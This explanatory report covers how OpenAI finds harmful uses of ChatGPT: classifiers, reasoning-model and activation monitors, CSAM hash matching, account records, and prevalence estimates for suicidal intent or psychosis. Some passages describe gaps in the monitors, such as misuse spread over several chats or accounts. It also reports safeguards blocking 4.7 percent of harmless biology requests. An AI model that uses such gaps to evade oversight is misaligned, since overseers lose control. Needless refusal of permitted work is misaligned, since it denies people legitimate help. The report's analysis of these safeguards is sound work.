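# Harmful uses of ChatGPT at scale, and how OpenAI learns of them without reading most conversations

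## What counts as misuse of ChatGPT, and who can see a conversation?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Users type or speak requests, and a language model writes answers. Most use is ordinary. For example, about one message in ten involved tutoring in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A small part is harmful. Scammers use ChatGPT to write to their victims, propagandists use it to invent supporters, and hackers use it to help them break into computer systems. Some users try to obtain sexual material involving children, or describe violence they mean to commit. Others write about wanting to die but have no wish to hurt anyone else.

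OpenAI finds out about these uses mainly through software that sorts messages into categories, and also through statistics, its own investigators, and reports from users and outsiders. People at the company read some conversations, but they could not read most of them. Consumers were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day around June 2025, according to the data graphics site Voronoi, which took the figure from a study by OpenAI and university researchers. At one message every ten seconds, a person could read 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so reading one day's messages would take about 900,000 people.

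That count is also old, from when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. By early December 2026 it had about 1.2 billion, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). If users still write as much on average as they did in 2025, the daily total is now above 4 billion.

### What the rules prohibit

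For enforcement purposes, misuse is use that breaks OpenAI's usage policies. The current version, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026 and groups its prohibitions under five headings. The first, on protecting people, is the broadest. Under it, users may not threaten or harass anyone, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or create intimate content without the subject's consent. It also prohibits terrorism, work on weapons, trade in illicit goods and malicious hacking, as well as less obvious items such as real-money gambling, safety testing that OpenAI did not ask for, and attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

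A second group of rules, on privacy, bans compiling or spreading private information about individuals without their authorization, building face-recognition databases without consent, and scoring people on their social behavior. A third group, on minors, bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether or not any of it is AI-generated, along with grooming, sextortion and any other sexualization of children. OpenAI reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. The rules also ban uses that would expose teenagers to graphic content, unhealthy dieting advice or dangerous challenges.

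The fourth heading, on manipulation and personal autonomy, covers fraud, scams, spam, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. It also covers academic dishonesty and the automation of high-stakes decisions in fields such as housing, credit, medicine and migration when no human reviews them. The last heading protects the public and also OpenAI's business, because it bars customers from using the company's models or their output to train substitutes.

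This list is broad enough that a student who hands in a generated essay and a person who seeks help with a bomb have both misused ChatGPT, so a total count of "violations" is a poor measure of harm. Permission can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI grants some partners case-by-case exceptions, and it allows national security and law enforcement uses only after its own review and approval.

The rules also change, which makes counts from different years hard to compare. OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tools to generate tweets or Instagram posts. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would instead monitor for violations through "a combination of automated and manual methods". For developers, at least, this shifted much of the work from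 vetting uses beforehand to detecting violations afterwards. The latest revision, described in *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), is more modest. OpenAI presents much of it as clarification, though it also adds approval requirements for companies that resell access to the models.

### Three kinds of people, one message

The rule on suicide bans promoting or facilitating it. A user who tells ChatGPT that they want to die has broken no rule, and OpenAI does not handle the conversation as it would a scam. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes software that redirects conversations showing signs of acute distress to models the company considers better suited to them. These models are meant to calm the exchange and point the person to crisis services where appropriate. People who break the rules to harm others and people who are themselves at risk need different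 responses, although software may flag both for using the same alarming words.

A third group uses that vocabulary for ordinary reasons. Crime novelists ask about murder, historians about massacres, nurses about overdoses, and reporters about how a fraud works. The policies have no general ban on dark subjects, and a system that treated every mention of one as misuse would wrongly flag many people with honest purposes.

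A hypothetical user asks ChatGPT, "How long could someone be gone before anybody started looking for them?" The user might be a man planning to abduct a former partner, a lonely person who is thinking of suicide and wondering whether anyone would notice, or a novelist whose plot needs a body to lie undiscovered. Even a careful reader could not tell from that sentence alone which of them wrote it.

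The rest of the conversation usually helps show what the user intends. Three pages of draft manuscript above the question suggest that the user is writing fiction, while a partner's daily timetable suggests that they may be planning violence. But context does not prove intent, because a person with violent plans can claim to be writing a novel, and a real novelist may never mention the book. The groups also overlap, since someone in despair may threaten other people as well.

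Each wrong guess harms a different person. If OpenAI mistakes the novelist for a kidnapper, the novelist loses an answer or even an account. If it mistakes the suicidal person for a rule-breaker, that person may get a policy warning when they most need help. And if it mistakes the kidnapper for a novelist, ChatGPT may answer the kidnapper's question.

### Messages, conversations, users, accounts, networks

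Figures on misuse come in several units. A message is a single entry in a conversation, or chat. A user is a person, and an account is a login, which a family may share. One user may also have several accounts. A network is a set of accounts that investigators attribute to a single operation, such as a fraud ring.

Suppose that 1,000 people each hold ten conversations in a week and send ten messages in each, and that one of them sends a single threat. The rate of threats is then one in 1,000 users, one in 10,000 conversations or one in 100,000 messages. The rate per user is a hundred times the rate per message, though both describe the same event. A reader who compares one company's rate per message with another's rate per user could conclude that the second company has a far worse problem, even if misuse is equally common at both.

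No fixed multiplier converts one unit into another, because people differ in how much they write. Heavy users count for more in a share of messages than in a share of users, and people's habits change over time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which draws on a 0.1 percent sample of newer accounts, users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A weekly rate will also normally be lower than a yearly one, because someone who mentions suicide once in a year is counted in only one week.

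The totals behind the rates also cover different things. In August 2025 OpenAI reported more than 3 billion messages a day, alongside a user count that included business and education plans, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). The 2.6 billion from around June covers consumers only. Some of the gap may come from growth over the summer and some from office workers, but the two numbers alone aren't enough to separate them. The word "user" can also be vague. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models reached more than one billion "active users", according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The phrase doesn't specify how recently a person had to have used the models, or whether the product was ChatGPT.

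Networks are the hardest unit to turn into a rate. One may consist of a single account and another of hundreds, and nobody knows how many operate undetected. If OpenAI reports shutting down ten networks, ten is only the number its investigators found, and there is no total to divide it by. Rates per user can look negligible even when they represent many people. One in 1,000 of 1.2 billion weekly users is 1.2 million people.

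### How good is a flag?

A classifier is a program, often a language model, that assigns a message, chat or account to a category. A flag is the classifier's mark that an item may need action or review. Four measures compare the flags with the truth, and an invented example illustrates all of them. In this example, ten of 1,000 chats contain a plan to defraud someone, and the classifier flags 28 chats.

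| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 970 | 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of chats that belong to the category, here 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of those 10 that the classifier flags, which is 8, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of innocent chats that it does not flag, 970 out of 990, or about 98 percent. Precision is the share of flagged chats that are fraud, 8 out of 28, or about 29 percent.

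So a classifier that is right about nearly all innocent chats can still be wrong about most of the chats it flags, because innocent chats far outnumber harmful ones. The effect grows as the harm gets rarer. If only one chat in 10,000 involved fraud, a million chats would contain 100 frauds. With the same recall and specificity, the classifier would catch 80 of them and also flag about 20,200 innocent chats. Precision would fall to about 0.4 percent, or roughly one real case in every 250 flags. If OpenAI suspended accounts on such a flag alone, nearly everyone it suspended would be innocent.

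The share of chats flagged is also a poor estimate of prevalence. In the table, the classifier flags 2.8 percent of chats, but only 1 percent involve fraud. Correcting for this requires good estimates of recall and specificity. Recall is hard to estimate because the two missed frauds are among 972 unflagged chats. Somebody has to examine a sample of unflagged chats, or plant known examples, to learn how many the classifier misses.

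### From the full text to a percentage

There are four levels of access to a conversation, and the invented question about a missing person looks different at each. The raw conversation is the full text, including the manuscript or the timetable, and perhaps a former partner's name and street. Redacted text leaves out names, addresses and other identifying details. A reader can still follow the story and may well be able to tell which of the three people is writing, without learning whom it concerns. A category label, such as "fiction" or "possible violence", comes without the text, so whoever sees it can't check it and has to trust the classifier. An aggregate is a count, rate or summary over many users that doesn't show any single chat, for example that 0.2 percent of last week's chats were labeled "possible violence".

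Each step down protects the user's privacy better but leaves less information to judge by. An aggregate can show that a kind of conversation is becoming more common, but nobody can use it to warn the former partner.

Saying that OpenAI learns of something "without reading" a conversation can only mean that no person read it, because software works on the raw conversation throughout. ChatGPT has to process a user's words to answer them, and OpenAI runs further checks. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools examine prompts, answers and uploaded files. A detection usually leads to a warning or a blocked reply. OpenAI may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, and "in a very limited set of circumstances" it bans the account.

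The claim is true in that narrower sense of the usage statistics OpenAI publishes, which are based on labels and aggregates, so nobody needs to open a chat to produce them. In its Signals reports, for instance, OpenAI gives the share of messages from each age group and ranks countries by messages per person. It includes figures for smaller regions, such as American states, only where they meet its privacy thresholds.

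For enforcement, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It also states that a team "may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions", so human reviewers may read what a user wrote. Reports from other users can also bring a chat to the team's attention.

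By default, parents who link their account to their teenager's cannot see the teenager's conversations. In rare cases, when OpenAI's software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may alert the parents, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

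## How do automatic systems detect prohibited content?

One user might ask ChatGPT how long someone could be gone before anybody started looking for them. Another might upload a photo of their toddler's rash and ask whether it needs a doctor. Software examines both messages, and in most such cases no employee sees them.

A user's question goes to text classifiers and may then go to a reasoning model, which compares it with a written policy. An uploaded photo goes through hash matching and an image classifier. OpenAI also uses blocklists of banned items, such as web addresses, which catch only items someone has already added. Violations go on the account's record and can lead to a warning or a ban.

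Some tools cover only parts of the product. In its transparency report for 2024 under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI said it used a specially trained version of its Moderation API, a classifier it also offers to outside developers, on several parts of its service. These included GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT that users build) and conversations that users share by link. OpenAI used separate classifiers to look for GPTs that impersonated known brands. By October 2025, it was describing classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

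### How a moderation classifier is built

Detection starts with a taxonomy, a list of defined categories. The Moderation API's categories include harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. The definitions have to settle awkward cases, such as whether a battle scene counts as violence. They also limit what the classifier can find. If "violence" covers only explicit threats and descriptions of injury, even a perfect classifier won't flag the question about the missing person.

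People then apply the definitions to a large number of example texts. If two people keep disagreeing about how a definition applies, it is probably unclear and somebody has to rewrite it. Examples of rare categories are hard to find by random sampling. If one message in 10,000 belongs to a category, people would have to read about ten million randomly chosen messages to collect 1,000 examples.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early moderation system for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The developers used an early version of the classifier to help choose which messages people labeled next, trained a better version on those labels, and repeated the process. This method, called active learning, let labelers spend their time on likely or doubtful cases instead of on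 millions of harmless messages, such as recipes and homework questions.

In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its scores move closer to the human labels. The developers hold back some labeled examples and test the finished model on them, because a model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

The result is a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Take the invented set of 1,000 chats again, ten of them fraudulent, and suppose that the earlier results came from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might change them like this:

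| Threshold | Chats flagged | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 8 | 29% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. At 0.2 the classifier would be useful for deciding which chats to examine more closely, but if each flag led to a ban, 81 innocent people would lose their accounts along with nine fraudsters.

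Each threshold gives a different precision and recall, so developers often plot one against the other across all thresholds and measure the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a new moderation model that improved this measure by 42 percent on an internal test of text and images. If that is a relative gain in a single overall score, the old model can have scored at most about 0.70, because a higher score would have put the new one above 1. The area also depends on the test set, because even random scores produce a larger area when more of the examples are harmful. The result is good evidence that the new model beat the old one on OpenAI's test, but it doesn't mean the new model catches 42 percent more harmful messages, and it can't be converted into an error rate for ChatGPT.

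### Reasoning models and written policies

A conventional classifier learns a rule from labeled examples. When the rule changes, people may need to relabel examples and retrain the model. A reasoning model can instead read the written policy along with the conversation, and reason about whether the conversation violates the policy before classifying it. OpenAI can then change what the model looks for by editing the policy. OpenAI has publicly released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard.

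A reasoning model may also handle rules with exceptions better than a small classifier does. If a policy allows fictional violence but prohibits help with planning a real attack, for example, the model can consider whether a question about a missing person is part of a draft manuscript. It can still reach the wrong answer, and it needs far more computation than a small classifier, which is a reason to use it selectively when there are billions of messages a day.

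### The two-stage monitor for biology and hacking

OpenAI combines the two kinds of model in its monitor for biological, chemical and hacking threats. In 2025, it activated its safeguards for high biological capability for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5. It did so for GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

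OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a monitor that scans the messages in all conversations. A fast filter first checks only whether a message concerns one of the monitored fields, so it may send on both a student's question about cell membranes and a request for help with a toxin. These messages go to a specially trained "safety reasoner", which places ChatGPT's response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

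Suppose, for example, that the safety reasoner needs 100 times as much computation per message as the topic filter, and that the filter passes on 20,000 of a million messages. Running both then takes as much computation as three million uses of the filter, compared with 100 million if every message went to the reasoner. However, dangerous messages that the filter misses never reach the reasoner. If the filter passes on 98 percent of dangerous messages and the reasoner recognizes 95 percent of those, the system catches about 93 percent. It therefore makes sense to set the filter's threshold low and use the reasoner to rule out harmless messages from students.

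For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model writes an answer, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The classifiers look for patterns in these numbers that tend to come before harmful output. When they find one, ChatGPT stops displaying the answer while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either continues or ends. The patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

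The system card for the preview of GPT-5.6, an earlier 2026 model, includes recall figures for the complete monitor. OpenAI tested the monitor on difficult examples that experts had checked. The examples came from real traffic and the company's own investigations, and some were synthetic.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 71.6% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 81.6% |

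The monitor missed about one in 19 of the biology cases and nearly one in five of the cybersecurity cases. If "overall" means that the monitor flagged the prompt, the answer or both, then the two checks tended to miss the same cases. If their misses had been unrelated, checking both would have caught more cases than it did, about 99 percent in biology and 95 percent in cybersecurity. This suggests that many cases are hard to recognize from either the prompt or the answer. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

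These percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic. Many real requests are presumably easier to classify than the test cases, but the test can't include kinds of misuse that nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

OpenAI argues that it can tolerate its monitor missing some prohibited biology requests, because someone trying to make a weapon would probably need tailored help at many steps, and frequent refusals or bans would hinder them. This argument is plausible if the misses are random, but much weaker if the monitor consistently fails on one type of request, since the same person could then get help repeatedly. OpenAI also trains the chat model's own refusals separately from the classifiers, so that both are less likely to fail on the same request.

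An outside test by SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks from AI, gives some idea of how much legitimate work the safeguards block, which recall doesn't measure. It covered the safeguards as a whole, including the model's own refusals. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, they stopped 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. But they also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from about 1 percent. OpenAI gives vetted biologists and security researchers wider access but still monitors their use.

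A later test shows why using more than one layer helps. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model without the system-level classifiers rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all.

### Known images, new images and the duty to report

The photo of the rash goes through different checks. OpenAI scans every image and video that users upload to its consumer services for CSAM, using tools and data from Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child-protection technology.

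One check is hash matching, in which software computes a short string, called a hash, from a file and looks for it in a database of hashes of known CSAM. An exact hash matches only identical copies, but other kinds are designed to stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The database doesn't need to contain the images, so a company can search for illegal pictures without keeping a collection of them. False matches are rare in a well-designed system because the software looks for particular images rather than judging what a picture shows.

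For the same reason, matching can't find an image that nobody has identified before, such as a newly taken photograph or a newly generated image. Thorn's classifiers cover this gap by estimating from an image's content whether it is likely to be CSAM. They can recognize new material, but they can also mistake an innocent picture for CSAM, and might do so with an image like the photo of the toddler's rash.

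OpenAI says it temporarily removes any image that a classifier flags and has a human moderator look at it. If the moderator decides the image is illegal, the company deletes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). If it isn't illegal, OpenAI still checks it against its usage policies. The parent should not be reported, but a stranger will have seen the photo. OpenAI does not state whether a moderator also opens every file that matches a known hash.

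When someone types a request for CSAM without uploading anything, there is no image to match, so detection depends on the text. Users who make these requests may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and may lose their accounts permanently if they persist, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). OpenAI described a stricter policy for CSAM uploads in 2024, listing them among the egregious violations for which it terminates accounts.

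United States law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, but it doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which has taken reports from the public and online services since 1998, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A report may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to law enforcement, so a flag first raised by software can lead to the police learning who a user is.

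### What the report counts mean

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold between 2024 and 2025, while pieces of content rose 23-fold. A typical report covered several items in 2024 but only about one in 2025, so part of the rise in reports probably reflects how OpenAI divided its material. The number of pieces is a safer measure of the change between those years, but OpenAI may count the same file again when it turns up in another account, and it sends supplementary reports when it has more information about a serious case. Neither column gives the number of offenders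 or of abused children.

Between 2025 and 2026 both columns grew by 69 percent. The number of weekly ChatGPT users also rose, by about 30 percent between the middle of 2025 and February 2026. User growth from one half-year to the other was probably larger, because ChatGPT already had more users by the middle of 2025 than in January. New products may also have contributed. The 2025 count includes no reports from OpenAI's video app Sora, which was released that September.

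Better detection raises the number of reports, just as more abuse does. If a new classifier finds 80 percent of the illegal images where the old one found 40 percent, reports double even if users upload the same material as before. The counts show that OpenAI is finding and reporting far more than it did in 2024, but not how much of the increase comes from a change in what users do. A fall in reports could likewise mean less abuse or a worse classifier.

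### An account's record

Most violations are less serious than CSAM, and for these OpenAI considers the user's history. In 2024 OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that they could lose their account. Users who repeatedly misuse a service may lose access to that service or to all of OpenAI's services. Software can remove a GPT from OpenAI's public catalog, but a human reviewer typically decides on the violations that can lead to a user losing their account.

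Waiting for several flags protects people from isolated mistakes. With the invented fraud classifier, which wrongly flags about 2 percent of innocent chats, someone who has ten innocent chats has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag, but a chance below 0.1 percent of three or more. This assumes the mistakes are independent, and for the crime novelist they aren't. If one chapter about a murder sets off the classifier, the next probably will too, and the novelist builds up a record that looks like persistent misuse.

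By September 2026 OpenAI had more options between a warning and a ban for accounts that its biology and cybersecurity monitors flag. Such an account may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, have the model refuse a wider range of its requests, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own customers, so that one customer's misuse doesn't have to cut off the others. Even so, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work.

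Users can generally appeal a termination, and a person reviews the appeal. Published figures on penalties can be misleading because OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes warnings in the category of suspensions.

### Fiction, slang and other languages

A classifier can label a text correctly and still be misleading about its author. The label "violence" fits a novelist's murder scene, and "self-harm" may fit a message from someone in crisis, but neither person has broken a rule. More accurate labels won't solve this, because the mistake is treating a description of the text as a judgment about the person.

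Slang also causes errors. "I'm dead" can mean that a joke was very funny, and "this exam is killing me" is a complaint about studying. Large language models handle such phrases much better than a list of forbidden words would. But slang keeps changing, and a classifier trained on last year's examples may misclassify a phrase that has since taken on a new meaning, whether harmless or threatening.

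OpenAI's earlier moderation model was known to be weaker in languages other than English. The September 2024 version improved on it in 98 percent of the languages OpenAI tested. The new version did better in Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian than the old one did in English. All nine languages have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of written text to learn from, so these results don't show that the model works equally well in a language with little text online, or for users who switch between two languages in one sentence.

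### Harm spread over several chats

Suppose the person who asked about the missing person had also asked on Monday how to find out when someone leaves work, and on Wednesday where to rent a van without windows. None of these messages would justify a flag on its own. Together they are alarming, though they could still be research for a novel, but a classifier that examines each chat separately cannot connect them.

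OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations about violence and self-harm in which, typically, no single message reveals the user's intention. It also runs the tests with what it calls safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on all of these tests. Safety context reduces privacy, because a system can connect Monday's chat with Wednesday's only if it keeps some information about Monday's.

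Combining the chats from one account can also miss abuse. In its analysis of hacking risks, OpenAI considers users who spread individually permissible steps across several accounts and products, in which case each account's record covers only part of the operation. OpenAI therefore also employs human investigators, who look for particular kinds of abuse, including activity that could be used to defraud people, and act against the accounts involved.

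## How many users show signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or dependence?

People in crisis usually break no rule, so counts of bans and CyberTipline reports leave most of them out. OpenAI published separate estimates for them in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. The estimates cover users who write about planning or intending suicide, users who seem unusually attached to the chatbot, and users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis means losing touch with reality, for example through delusions, and mania is a state of abnormal energy and confidence.

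| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used that figure to make the same conversion. At the same rates, the 1.2 billion users of December 2026 would include 1.8 million, 840,000 and 1.8 million people in the three groups. The groups overlap, so adding them up counts some people more than once. The total in 2025 was between 1.2 million, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they didn't overlap at all.

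In the row on suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The number of people who at least hint at suicide is therefore probably higher than 1.2 million, but OpenAI gave no figure.

On average, people who show these signs do so in only a few messages a week. At the August 2025 rate of 3 billion messages a day, 0.01 percent of messages is about 2.1 million a week. Divided among 560,000 people, that is roughly four messages each, out of the 26 or so that an average user sends. Because the 0.01 percent is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015 percent, or two to six messages each.

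OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but newer ones are hard to find. OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), contains test results but no new rates. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers, which measured time spent on ChatGPT, not how many teenagers were in distress. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2 percent used it for more than three hours in a row, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story.

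### How OpenAI defined the signs

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times report is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Executives learned of the problem partly from users' emails about conversations in which ChatGPT had supposedly explained the mysteries of the universe. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, a team under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, calculated the published rates from a statistical sample of conversations.

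To count such conversations, OpenAI defines them in guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. Staff first map the kinds of harm and start measuring them with tests, user research and data from real conversations. Outside clinicians then review the definitions. OpenAI retrains the model or changes the product, and measures again.

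The totals depend on how OpenAI defined each category. It began its mental-health taxonomy with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It didn't give depression its own category because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. A user who is severely depressed or has an eating disorder, but expresses no suicidal intent, may therefore be missing from all three estimates. The emotional reliance category covers people whose attachment to ChatGPT comes at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, so someone who talks to it every evening but still sees friends shouldn't count.

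Some signs don't sound like distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger. A student could write nearly the same sentence as a joke after a night of studying.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work, for example by writing ideal answers or rating different models' answers. In reviews of more than 1,800 answers about serious situations, they found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

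The clinicians' 71 to 77 percent agreement was about whether ChatGPT had answered well. The prevalence estimates depend on whether a user's words are a sign of psychosis or suicidal intent, and OpenAI published no figure for agreement on that judgment. Some agreement also happens by chance. If two clinicians each called half of all answers undesirable at random, they would agree 50 percent of the time, and 71 to 77 percent would be only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

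### Why a score of 91 percent doesn't mean a failure rate of 9 percent

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. In the suicide and self-harm conversations, the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidance 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the August version. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* took this to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9 percent of the time.

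But OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it graded the answers on several safety conditions, so an answer could fail for reasons other than a missing helpline. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic.

Choosing hard cases can also make progress look larger than it is. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which gave those models low starting scores. In the test on psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of inadequate answers fell from 73 percent to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. For real conversations of this kind, OpenAI estimated a reduction of only 65 percent.

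Even the estimate for real conversations gives no failure rate, because OpenAI did not publish the starting level. The rate after the update would be 3.5 percent if 10 percent of answers fell short in August, but 0.35 percent if only 1 percent did. OpenAI also gave no starting level for the May 2026 update. It reported that safe answers in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", which could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

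### When one message in 10,000 is real

In a footnote to its October estimates, OpenAI compares detecting these conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that the same share of messages, one in 10,000, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Suppose a classifier has 99 percent recall and 99.9 percent specificity, much better than the invented fraud classifier. It checks a million messages, 100 of which contain real signs. It would correctly flag 99 messages and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so its precision would be only 9 percent, and it would flag 11 times as many messages as actually contain signs.

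Anyone who knows the recall and the specificity can correct for this. The flagged rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.001099 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.000099 / 0.989, which brings back the true rate of 0.01 percent. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. Here is what the formula gives for the same 1,099 flags if someone assumes a slightly different value:

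| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | slightly below zero |
| 99.90% | 0.01% |
| 99.91% | 0.02% |

Changing the assumed false positive rate by one hundredth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it impossible. At 3 billion messages a day, doubling it would add about 300,000 daily messages with signs of psychosis or mania, even though the messages themselves were the same. Recall matters much less. If it were 80 percent instead of 99, the estimate would rise only from 0.01 percent to about 0.012 percent.

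Having people read the flagged messages avoids much of the problem. In a random sample of 400,000 messages, this classifier would flag about 440, and a careful reader would find that about 40 were real cases. That gives a true rate of 0.01 percent, give or take about a third because of sampling error, without assuming a specificity. It also intrudes on privacy, because someone has to read all 440 messages, including some from people at their most vulnerable, though redacting them first would reduce the intrusion. In its October post, OpenAI did not give its sample size, recall or specificity, or say whether people checked any of the flagged messages, so outsiders can't work out a margin of error.

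Estimating rates per user requires an even better classifier. If the mistakes of the classifier in the example were independent, someone who sends 26 harmless messages a week would have a 2.6 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once. That is 37 times OpenAI's 0.07 percent. OpenAI must therefore have used a method that produces far fewer false flags, required more than one flag per user, or corrected its estimate for false flags.

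A test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers suggests that detection can also miss a lot in practice. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, 凤凰网 reported. The testers said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The test doesn't measure the classifier's recall, because an alert requires more than a flag, but it gives parents reason to doubt that the alerts catch anything close to 99 percent of such conversations.

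### The studies of emotional use

OpenAI had begun studying attachment before it made these estimates. In March 2025, it published two linked papers with the MIT Media Lab. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to analyze more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

The researchers gave a language model a conversation and a question about it, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name like "honey", and the model answered yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. Another 20 checked for specific behavior, such as expressing affection or seeking support, but each ran only if a related broad classifier returned yes, which saved a great deal of computation on unrelated chats.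 The model made about 36 million classifications, or 12 per conversation. The researchers stored the labels with an internal user number to follow changes over time, and kept none of the text for the study.

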